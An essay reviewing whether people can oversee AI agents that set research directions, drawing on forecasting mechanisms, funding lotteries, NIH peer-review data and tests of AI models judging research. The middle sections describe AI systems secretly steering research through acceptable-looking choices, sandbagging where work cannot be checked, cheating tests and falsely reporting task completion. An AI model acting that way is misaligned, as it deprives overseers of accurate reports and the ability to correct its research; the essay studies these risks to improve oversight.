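Very little real research has tested any of this. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on a set of possible self-experiments. The author ran two of them, one on a method of timed work and one on vitamin D₃, and scored the forecasts. The author admits that drawing a conclusion from two scores is very bad statistical practice.

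### When the result is ten years away

A forecaster who will be paid in 2036 can still have a reason to be honest in 2026. If they discount money by 10% a year, roughly tripling the payment makes up for the ten-year delay. But the overseer has to choose now whose forecasts to believe, with no record of how well anyone predicts results ten years ahead.

The usual remedy is to score the forecast against something that comes sooner. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, lists audits, proxy measures and the reports of other experts as candidates. The danger is that an adviser may influence the verdict that decides their own pay, for instance by writing a report that persuades the later auditor. Della Penna's central condition for honest advice is

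γ > D + 2Lε

γ is how much more the adviser expects to earn from honesty than from a lie, D is their stake in the decision, L is how much the verdict can change their pay, and ε is how far their own report can shift the probabilities of the verdict. With a score between 0 and 1, L is 1. Reporting 5% for a direction whose chance is 50% lowers the expected score by 0.2025, so an adviser with no stake will stay honest as long as ε is below about 0.10. Larger payments can overcome a stake in the decision because they raise γ without changing D, but they can't overcome influence over the auditor because they raise L by the same factor as γ.

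Small lies about long shots are harder to prevent. Claiming that A has a 10% chance when it has 5% is enough to get the wrong direction funded, but it lowers the forecaster's expected score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Even a slight influence over the auditor would be worth more to the forecaster than that loss.

Another possibility is a *self-resolving market*, which pays early forecasters according to what later, better-informed forecasters report, so nobody has to observe the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets give participants an incentive to report honestly only if they share a common prior, meaning that they would all give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Researchers often disagree about a new direction even when they have read the same papers, which suggests that they don't share one. A self-resolving market, or a panel that reviews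 the project after three years, would pay them for predicting their colleagues' opinions, even if those colleagues are wrong about which directions matter.

### Funders' partial lotteries

Some research funders already choose partly at random, though mainly to save reviewers' effort and reduce bias. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. Reviewers decide whether each proposal is viable and could be transformative, and the council draws the winners at random from those that pass. In 2017 Germany's Volkswagen Foundation began drawing additional projects by lot from the shortlist its jury had used. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals near the funding line that its panels cannot rank against each other. The British Academy introduced a partial lottery for small grants in 2022.

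A draw makes winners and losers comparable on average, so a funder that follows both groups can estimate what its money achieved. Some losers will find money elsewhere, which makes the grants look less useful than they were. The Volkswagen Foundation's arrangement allows a comparison closer to the overseer's problem, between projects the jury chose and projects drawn at random from the same shortlist. If the jury's choices do no better, its final selection added little.

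Such comparisons need more projects than most of these schemes have. If each group had 50 projects and one group succeeded 10% of the time, a trial would reliably detect a difference only if the other group succeeded at least about 32% of the time. Distinguishing a 10% success rate from a 5% one would again take about 430 projects in each group.

Lotteries could also make forecasts easier to score. If 60 proposals pass review and 20 win grants in the draw, each has a one-in-three chance, so a funder that asked reviewers for probabilities beforehand would only have to multiply the scores for funded proposals by three. But proposals that fail review never enter the draw, so misjudging them doesn't affect a reviewer's score. A funder could give each of them a 2% chance of a grant. If it rejected 200 proposals a year, it would fund about four of them, and would need more than a century to fund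 430.

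## The argument that research strategy escapes meaningful review

Approving reasons, tracing credit for results and scoring forecasts are all ways to judge a single choice. A research programme is a long series of choices, and sceptics doubt that judging them one by one amounts to judging where the programme is going. An overseer could find every proposal sensible without ever deciding that the programme should end up where it did.

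### How small choices add up

Suppose an agent chooses what to do next 20 times in a row, and each time a reviewer would find four of the options equally acceptable. The reviewer would then approve any of 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, different programmes. The reviews would still be useful. If the agent had ten options each time and the reviewer rejected six, the reviews would rule out all but one in every 91 million possible programmes. But the reviewer has no say in which of the remaining programmes the agent follows. That depends on the agent's habits, which experiments are easiest to run, or perhaps a goal that the agent keeps to itself.

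This matters only if the four options differ in value, which they may do in ways the reviewer cannot see. If each of 20 choices gives up 2% of the programme's value, the programme ends with 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of what it could have been worth, even though no single choice was bad enough for a reviewer to object.

A consistent lean can also leave a key assumption untested. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, one of the four acceptable options would test an assumption that the whole programme rests on. An agent that picked at random would run at least one such test with a probability of 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. An agent that leans away from these tests, perhaps because its training rewarded positive results, might never run one. Each of the 20 approvals would still be reasonable, because the other three options were also acceptable.

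Counting the trillion possible programmes overstates the problem, since most differ only in details such as the order of two experiments. Early results will also expose some poor choices before the agent makes its next choice. The danger is greatest when the unseen differences all bias the research in the same direction.

*Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers a deceptive AI that exploits this freedom. Researchers ask it which experiments to prioritise, and it gives sound advice each time but systematically leaves out things they have overlooked. The paper proposes training the AI in a game against an opponent that looks for harmful patterns in its answers and tries to produce equally good answers without them. The AI should then spread its choices across the good answers instead of always favouring those that serve a hidden purpose. The proposal still needs experimental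 evidence, and one critic argued that the game could push a well-behaved AI into giving harmful answers about half the time. Even if it worked, it would only stop the AI from steering the research in secret, and somebody would still have to decide where the research should go.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues class steering research as a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. They expect training to make reviewers' blind spots matter more. An agent that learns from people's approval learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people miss.

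Suppose that 20 out of every 100 proposals have an obvious flaw, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 5 have a subtle flaw, which they catch 10% of the time. On average, 6.5 flawed proposals get through. Training the agent then reduces the number with obvious flaws to 2. If the number with subtle flaws stays at 5, only 4.7 flawed proposals get through, although reviewers now catch a third of the flaws instead of three quarters. But if the agent has replaced some obvious flaws with subtle ones, so that 10 proposals now have subtle flaws, 9.2 get through. Reviewers then approve more flawed proposals than they did before training, even though the agent produces fewer than half as many.

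Bowkis and colleagues do not measure which of these happens. They point out that models already make many errors in complex research, which seem to get worse on harder tasks. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures show that the errors exist but not that review fails to stop them.

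AI errors may also differ from human ones. A research agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called scheming_test.py, where the model under test can see the name and work out that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Some errors may be in arguments that no person can follow. Agents also produce research quickly, which puts reviewers under pressure to read it quickly.

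Errors that several projects share are especially hard to see when proposals are reviewed one at a time. Suppose an overseer funds ten directions, each with a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption that has an even chance of being true, and each direction succeeds 60% of the time if the assumption is true and never if it is false. Each still has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that all ten fail is now about 50%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such correlations to be stronger in research done by AI, because copies of a model share their training, and they worry most about combining the results into a single verdict on safety.

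In the later stages of automation, when people act much like a funding body, they expect agents to invent research paradigms and measures of success as well as methods. Any flaw in an agent's measure of success would affect all the later research that optimises for that measure, even if people reviewed every project carefully.

#### Why later research may not correct the error

Most sciences can recover from poor judgement about research directions, as physics recovered from the aether, because researchers who build on a wrong idea find that it fails and revise it. Bowkis and colleagues think this correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

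Proponents of this argument doubt that AI alignment can rely at all on eventual results to reveal a bad choice of research direction. Researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the real system. If they wrongly conclude that the next system is safe, a company may deploy it before anybody finds the mistake.

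This reasoning applies most directly to the final verdict on a system. A team that picks an unproductive direction early usually loses time but can still change course. The choice becomes dangerous if it determines what evidence is available when the verdict is due. For example, every team might have worked on the same kind of honesty test, so nobody developed the one that would have revealed the fault.

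### Judgement that nobody can put into words

Review could also become harder if AI becomes very good at choosing directions. New doctoral students mostly reason about the experiment in front of them and follow recent work. Established researchers have developed a feel over years for what will be productive, but often cannot explain it. An AI agent that does many papers' worth of research in a week could develop a much richer feel from more research than any person has seen. If the agent cannot put this into words, the overseer must either follow its choices blindly or insist on reasons and lose the benefit of its judgment.

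Overseers already face a mild version of this dilemma with senior scientists, whom they often fund because of their record. An AI agent could quickly build a record on short experiments, but that would be weak evidence of how well it chooses directions that take years. The full dilemma is hypothetical for now, since it requires an agent whose choices are both better than an expert's and impossible to explain.

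Christiano described a more general difficulty, the *informed oversight* problem. It arises when an overseer wants to maximise some value U and rewards an agent's action y with an estimate of U(y). If the agent cannot predict the errors in that estimate, maximising its reward also means doing its best to maximise U. The short reference article *Informed oversight* points out that this condition is hard to meet even when the overseer is smarter than the agent.

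For example, a student might spend six months with a dataset and learn that half of it is unreliable. The professor, who has not seen the data, estimates that a project based on it is worth 10 and that an alternative is worth 8. The student knows the first project is worth only 2. If the student is rewarded according to the professor's estimate, the student does best by proposing the first project, even though the professor is the better scientist.

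The professor could refuse any project whose consequences they do not fully understand, but every project has consequences that nobody foresees. Asking "Would I approve of this if it had been my own idea?" doesn't solve the problem either. The professor's own ideas may also have flaws, but nobody picked those ideas because the professor would overlook the flaws. To solve this, the overseer would have to learn what the agent knows about the proposal, for instance by questioning it, reading its notes or examining its internal workings. Questioning would not help with taste that the agent cannot put into words.

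### How much of the research people can evaluate

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful because he thinks people can evaluate some kinds of research much better than others. In what he calls "number-go-up" research, they only have to check whether a score improved. In normal science, which for him includes mathematics, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct, and they have a good record of doing so. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the questions, so people have to rely on thinking about them, and their record is much weaker.

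Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science, so he expects people to be able to supervise AI agents that do it. Those agents could do a huge amount of work on ways to evaluate the rest of the research. Some of these methods would help people judge a piece of research directly, for instance by having other AI systems look for its flaws. Others would examine the system that produced it, to see whether its good behaviour on tasks people can check carries over to tasks they cannot. An overseer might compare an AI adviser's accuracy on research directions that took a week, a month and a year to produce results, and see how quickly it declines.

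Carlsmith does not assume that all this will succeed. He finds it hard to see how AI help could let average online crowdworkers evaluate new work in string theory. He also accepts that a scheming AI could behave well where people can check its work, but withhold its best research where they can't.

Anthropic's automated researchers made rapid progress on problems with a clear score, which supports the first part of this plan. That work did not test whether such progress makes judgements about strategy easier to check. Even when the work within each of two directions is normal science, choosing between them can be a conceptual question, because nobody will run the experiment that would settle it.

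#### Working around poor taste

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks a lack of research taste need not hold automation back. His *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that people need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could read and understand the model's work because it is in their own field.

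If taste still proves hard to automate, Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste. Models could also try many ideas, including ones a person with better taste would skip. People could filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones. Leike adds that decisions based on taste take up only a small part of his team's research time, so automating the engineering would still help a lot.

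Anthropic's experiments have tested the strategy of trying many ideas, and it worked when a score was used to filter them. Replication removes most false successes that are due to chance. If 10 out of 1,000 ideas really work and each useless one has a 5% chance of looking good, the first round produces about 50 false successes, and repeating the tests leaves two or three of them. But if the test is flawed, a useless idea may pass every time. Replication also cannot show that a question was worth asking. A laboratory head may take only an afternoon to commit a team for five years, so the time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance.

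Leike acknowledges that much of his team's 2025 research on AI-assisted oversight aimed to improve models at hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. Their best guess was that reasoning does not help with the tasks for which they had correct answers.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from engineering becoming easier. If anyone can run experiments, knowing which ones to run becomes more valuable, and the people who are good at it become the bottleneck. In March 2026, Africa expected strategic judgement to be the last part of alignment research that AI takes over, and did not expect much of it to be automated within 18 months. Africa admits that the evidence is mostly that people predicting the automation of other research had not claimed AI could do this part. Such judgement may also turn out to be a product of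 reasoning and search, Africa acknowledges, in which case models could acquire it suddenly.

### Ways to review strategy

Some practical measures would narrow the agent's unreviewed freedom without requiring the overseer to know everything the agent knows.

A reviewer who sees several rival proposals can ask why the agent prefers one of them, rather than only check that it is acceptable. The closest thing to a test of such comparisons is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), in which experienced researchers scored AI safety proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers reported strong confidence, and estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time. AI models agreed less often. This suggests that people can reach fairly consistent preferences, but agreement does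 not show that the preferred proposal would have produced better research. Keeping only the confident judgements also removes many close calls, which are the choices where an agent is free to follow its own preference.

If the agent lists the options it considered and why it rejected each one, an overseer can look back over 20 choices and notice that the agent rejected the same kind of test every time. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar measure, in which agents have to point out their important decisions. But because the agent writes the list, it can leave out a good alternative or describe it badly. No one seems to have tested whether such records help people catch a poor strategy.

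Records from finished projects can also be used to test agents. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving an agent the notes and code up to some point and comparing how it continues with what people did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a small version of this, using research sessions in which a person had taken a detour. Models received the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another model, which was also told how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the person's choice. This tests the models' judgement over a single step but doesn't test whether a record helps an overseer.

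A team can fix its stopping conditions in advance. In the version of direction A that starts with a pilot year, the chance of a result worth 100 falls to 2% after a bad pilot. If finishing the project takes resources worth 5, carrying on loses 3 on average. A rule to stop whenever the chance falls below 5% would prevent that, even if the team had by then found reasons to continue. Medical researchers often set stopping rules before a clinical trial begins, so such rules are workable when everyone agrees on what to measure. But clinical trials don't show whether the rules would work for choosing research directions, where a strict rule could also end a project whose early failures were informative.

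**Commissioning independent proposals.** The overseer asks someone else to propose the next step without seeing the agent's choice. In the earlier example, where one option in four would test the programme's central assumption, a second proposer choosing at random would suggest that test in about five of 20 proposals. The overseer would have about five occasions to ask why the agent had not. A copy of the same agent might never suggest it, since the copies in Anthropic's April experiment tended to converge unless they had different starting points. That experiment did not test whether independent proposals help an overseer notice a mistaken strategy.

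Bowkis and colleagues also mention the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They expect such measures to help but not to be enough, because the measures improve human judgement without removing its limits. They suggest testing designs for review on problems that experts can judge and non-experts cannot. Non-experts would use each design to supervise an agent, and experts would then check how well the non-experts had done. In another proposed exercise, one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a second team tries to find them. Both exercises could be done now and would provide much better evidence than the history of physics about whether people can review strategy.

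### Who sets research directions now

People still set research directions at Anthropic. According to the company, by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase and could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it was much weaker at choosing goals. People decided which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic describes this kind of judgement as a human advantage "for now".

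This arrangement puts more weight on each person's decisions. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Someone who directs four times as much work in the same hours can give each choice only a quarter of the attention. Anthropic also reports that its staff now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. After its April experiment, Anthropic expected the main bottleneck in alignment research to move towards designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. The people who design those evaluations also set the direction of research, because the agents will pursue whatever scores well.

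Outside tests had similar results. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Mythos 5.2, which it considered substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. METR was uncertain, but thought the new model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

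Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

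## How well human reviewers pick research that pays off

Approving a research direction in advance is useful only if the approver can predict better than chance how valuable it will turn out to be. Science funding provides the longest record of such judgements. Much of the best evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and its main grant for individual projects, the R01. A panel of scientists scores each application, and NIH converts the score into a percentile from 0 to 100, where 0 is best. Each of NIH's institutes then funds applications roughly in order of percentile until its money runs out.

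### What review scores predict

The largest analysis of these scores, published in 2015, covered 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. It counted the papers each grant produced within five years, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that drew on them. Reviewers could appear accurate just by favoring well-known applicants, so the analysis compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier papers, grants, training and institution. After these adjustments, a percentile score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer patents, and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1% of their year. The scores were therefore most informative about exceptional results, but they did not help to screen out rarely cited papers.

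Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the 102,740 grants in the same data with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Percentile explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Using percentile to choose between a grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half would pick the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

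These two results mostly describe the same pattern, though they sound contradictory. In Fang and colleagues' sample, each extra percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average, so grants ten points apart differed by an average of 96. But citations varied so much among grants with similar percentiles, with a standard deviation of about 600, that a ten-point gap is little help in predicting which of two grants will do better. Funding the better-scored half of this sample instead of a random half would have gained roughly 45 citations per grant, when the average grant received about 300. That gain would add up for NIH over thousands of grants, but an overseer who picks one direction a year would hardly notice it.

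*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that panels can recognise the top 2% of proposals and the weak ones, but essentially cannot rank those in between, where most funding lines fall. That may be slightly too harsh. Fang and colleagues tested whether grants at each percentile had significantly more citations than every group with a worse percentile, and only those at the 2nd percentile or better did. Grants in the middle would also fail this test if citations declined gradually as percentiles worsened, so panels may have some ability to rank them.

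Funded grants also cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Suppose scores have a correlation of r with later value across all applications, and the funded group's scores have only k times the spread of the whole. If the relation is a straight line with equal noise throughout, the correlation within the funded group is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With bell-shaped scores, k is 0.47 for the top fifth. A correlation of 0.5 among all applications, which explains 25% of the variation, would fall to 0.26 in that group and explain only 7%. Applying the formula in reverse to Fang and colleagues' correlation of about 0.09 gives about 0.19 for all applications, which would explain 3.5% of the variation. The narrow range therefore accounts for some of the weakness, but most of the variation would remain unexplained even without it.

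The few badly scored grants that did get money are not a safe basis for estimating how unfunded proposals with similar scores would have done. About 1% of the grants in the 2015 analysis had percentiles worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse percentiles received *more* citations. NIH staff had made exceptions for them, presumably because they saw something the panel had missed. Ordinary proposals with the same scores might have done much worse.

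### How far reviewers agree

A review score cannot predict much if other reviewers would have scored the same application differently. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Reviewers of the same application did not agree on its quality in either their scores or their written critiques, and the result seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

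Discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but not between panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. An overseer can therefore infer little from one committee's consensus about whether another committee would have reached the same one.

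All 25 applications had eventually won NIH funding, so this experiment also covered a narrow range of quality. UW–Madison, where the researchers worked, summarized the result by saying that reviewers could not tell proposals apart once the weaker ones were removed.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, grant proposals, found low agreement, but not zero. They used reviews by 412 scientists of 48 proposals, half of which NIH had turned down the first time. About 26 people reviewed each proposal. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. If one review has reliability ρ, the average of n independent reviews has reliability

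nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With three reviewers, which is typical at NIH, reliability was 0.2. That implies a reliability of 0.08 for a single reviewer, and NIH would need twelve reviewers to reach 0.5.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was higher there, between 0.18 and 0.29. The table applies the formula to NIH and to the Norwegian funders with the lowest and highest figures. A common threshold for good reliability is 0.75.

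| Funder | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Twelve reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 36 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 14 |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 8 |

The reliability of reviewers' scores limits how well they can predict later results. If reliability is 0.2, the scores can explain at most 20% of the variation in those results, however much the reviewers know. The first column applies to a laboratory head who judges a team's proposals alone.

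In Forscher and colleagues' data, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. They agreed much less about the significance of the project, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Their written reasons varied even more. Forscher and colleagues counted different kinds of words in each critique, such as praise and criticism, and estimated that it would take at least 86 reviewers to make these counts reasonably reliable. Counting words is a crude way to compare arguments, but the result is a reason for caution about process-based supervision, which depends on reviewers being able to recognise good reasons.

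Choosing better reviewers may not make reviews more reliable. Hesselberg and colleagues expected subject experts to agree with each other more than general panel members did, but the experts disagreed about 15% more. Stable habits such as harshness accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so retraining or replacing the harshest reviewers would change little. Adding independent reviewers helps more because their errors partly cancel out.

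Reviewers agree more easily on weak proposals than on strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed about whether to fund an application in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top ones. Some of that gap would arise by chance if reviewers put most applications below the funding line.

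### Novel and risky proposals

Reviewers may also share a dislike of unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested for this during a real grant competition at a medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They hid the applicants' names and randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 researchers, who gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The team measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

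After adjusting for the applicant's record, the topic and the form of the proposal, Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. Reviewers also scored proposals close to their own field about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones. Because reviewers were assigned to proposals at random, closeness itself must have caused this difference, and Boudreau and colleagues think that experts see more problems in work near their own field.

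The experiment did not measure how good the proposals were. The most novel ones may have deserved lower scores because they were more likely to fail, so the experiment shows that reviewers penalized novelty but not that they were wrong to do so.

*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines whether the NIH renewed grants after their first results, using 103,164 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015. It measures risk in four ways. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth.

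| Sign of risk in the grant's papers | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extreme results, either hits or failures | 9.5 |
| Disrupting earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 |
| Moving away from the investigator's own past work | 6.9 |
| Standing apart from what others in the field study | 4.0 |

Novelty, by contrast, was associated with higher renewal rates. This need not conflict with Boudreau and colleagues' result. Every grant up for renewal had already been funded once, so reviewers may have already rejected the proposals they found too strange. The novel projects that were funded had results to show, and a novel idea is easier to approve once it has worked.

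All four risk measures are based on what a grant produced, so a panel that declined to renew a failed grant may have been reacting to the failure rather than the risk. A scientist who expects this still has the same reason to avoid risky work. In a later version, Azoulay and Greenblatt report that the penalty is larger for new investigators.

They also offer evidence that the penalty is too large. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the risky ones more often than papers from the safe ones, as one would expect if risky grants had to meet a higher standard. But this compares averages, which could differ even if the standard were the same. Suppose NIH renews every grant worth at least 5, and the safe grants that pass are worth 5 or 6 while the risky ones are worth 5 or 20. The risky grants would then do better on average.

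Averaging scores can also disadvantage unusual proposals. *Choose Your Moments* points out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings. If three reviewers score one proposal 10, 10 and 3, and all give another an 8, the second has the higher average, 8 to 7.7, although two of the three preferred the first.

### Results that arrive decades later

All the evidence on later results depends on when somebody stops counting. The 2015 analysis stopped in 2013, only five years after its last grants began. In the same year Qing Ke and colleagues studied delayed recognition in about 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, then measured how far it fell below the line:

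B = Σ [ℓ(t) − c(t)] / max(1, c(t))

Here c(t) is the paper's citations in year t, ℓ(t) is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the best year. A paper with 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 citations in successive years has a B of 0. A paper with no citations for five years and then 10 in the next year has a B of 20, and one with no citations for fifty years and then 10 in the next has a B of 245.

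A 1958 paper on making graphite oxide had one of the highest scores for delayed recognition. It attracted little attention until physicists isolated graphene in 2004 and chemists wanted a way to produce it in bulk. Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between papers recognized this late and ordinary ones, so moderate delays are common.

Delay matters most if it affects some kinds of work more than others. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan found in 2017 that highly novel papers were more likely than others to become top-cited, but took longer to do so. A reviewer who avoids novel work would therefore look better after three years than after fifteen. Famous late successes are weak evidence of how often reviewers are wrong, because nobody lists the papers that were rightly neglected. A funder in 1958 also had no way to know that researchers would later isolate graphene.

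### What happened to the rejected proposals

Most rejected proposals leave no results to study. For instance, *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined 227 successful applications out of 2,063.

Researchers can estimate how some rejected applicants would have done with a grant by comparing applicants just above and just below a funding line. Suppose those just above go on to publish 15 papers each and those just below publish 14. If the groups were otherwise alike, the grant added one paper, and the rejected applicants would have published 15 if they had won. In 2011, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found an effect of about this size at NIH, where a grant added one paper over five years, or 7%. Many of the rejected applicants had found other funding. A funder can learn from this comparison how the researchers it rejected fared, but not whether they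 pursued the directions it rejected.

Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won NIH grants with 623 who narrowly missed. The near misses were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but 16.1% of the papers published over the next five years by those who stayed became hits, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for weaker scientists dropping out. Rejection may have motivated some people, but there is no sign here that panels had picked the stronger scientists among applicants near the cutoff.

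Such comparisons don't cover proposals far below the funding line. NIH's institutes have different budgets, so a score that wins money at one may miss at another, which widens the range of funded scores a little. A sudden increase in money widens it further, as in 2009, when an economic stimulus law let NIH fund projects that its regular budget would not have covered. Hyunwoo Park and colleagues found in 2015 that NIH's regular projects produced more papers on average, with more impact, than these extra ones. That suggests that NIH's choices do help separate stronger proposals from those below the usual line. However, the stimulus money came with a short deadline, which may have limited what the extra projects produced.

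### Funding people for longer

If reviewers are poor at ranking good projects, a funder could review projects less often. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which supports biomedical scientists for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. They compared 73 of its investigators with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who typically depended on grants from the NIH, which has shorter funding cycles and tolerates failure less.

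After weighting the groups to make their earlier careers similar, they estimated that the institute's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and moved further into new topics. One would expect people taking bolder directions to have both more successes and more failures.

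The study cannot isolate the effect of reviewing less often, because the institute's investigators also received generous, stable money and considerable prestige. Its selectors may also have noticed promise that publication records did not show. The institute chose whom to trust from among scientists who already had strong records. An overseer has much less evidence for deciding whether to trust a newcomer or an agent without a record.

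### What an overseer can take from this

The evidence supports using reviewers to reject clearly flawed proposals and to pick out the rare outstanding one. When several good proposals remain, an overseer should treat small differences in score as ties. Collecting several independent scores before any discussion would show how firm a preference is, and the overseer should take a second look at a proposal that divides reviewers before rejecting it for its average score. The overseer has reason to expect low scores for the most novel proposals, but no good estimate of how much to correct them.

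Azoulay (2023) recommends that NIH let researchers use its records on all applications, including rejected ones, and run randomised trials of changes to peer review. NIH destroys individual scores to protect confidentiality, so even its own staff cannot reconstruct every reviewer's score. Storing the scores securely would let researchers test whether disagreement among reviewers predicts anything.

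The most informative trial would fund some proposals at random from the whole range of scores, then have people who do not know the scores judge the results years later. The number needed to detect a correlation of r, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, is about

n = (2.8 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

If the true correlation across all applications is 0.19, as Fang and colleagues' result implies, a trial would need about 215 grants to detect it. That is less than 5% of the R01s NIH funded in an average year between 1980 and 2008. A trial confined to the top fifth of applications would need about 1,000 grants, because the correlation there is only 0.09. Even 1,000 grants would be too few to show whether panels reject the rarest breakthroughs, and a result like the graphite oxide paper would arrive long after the trial had ended.

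## How well AI models pick research that pays off

A language model can read a proposal in seconds. If it could also tell good research directions from bad ones, it could take on the approval decisions that human reviewers make slowly and often unreliably. Several groups have tested models for this since 2025. Most report the percentage of pairs or proposals that a model judged correctly, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the groups defined the correct answer differently. Some used experimental results, while others used experts' preferences, peer reviewers' scores or citations. A model that matches experts' preferences may only have learned to imitate people who are poor at predicting results.

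### Predicting which of two methods wins

The most direct test uses pairs of ideas that researchers have already tried, so the results of both are known. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built such a test from AI conference papers. Each question gives a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, the benchmarks that measure it, and descriptions of two methods. The model predicts which method did better on more of the benchmarks.

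Wen and colleagues compared methods only within the same paper, because experiments in different papers may use different data or settings. Papers tend to describe their own method fully and its rivals briefly, so the team took descriptions of rivals from the papers that introduced them. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the 1,585 test pairs against the papers. In repeated spot checks, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

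The model answered each question twice, with the methods in a different order, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and a consistent but irrelevant preference would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 52% when it could search older papers. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%.

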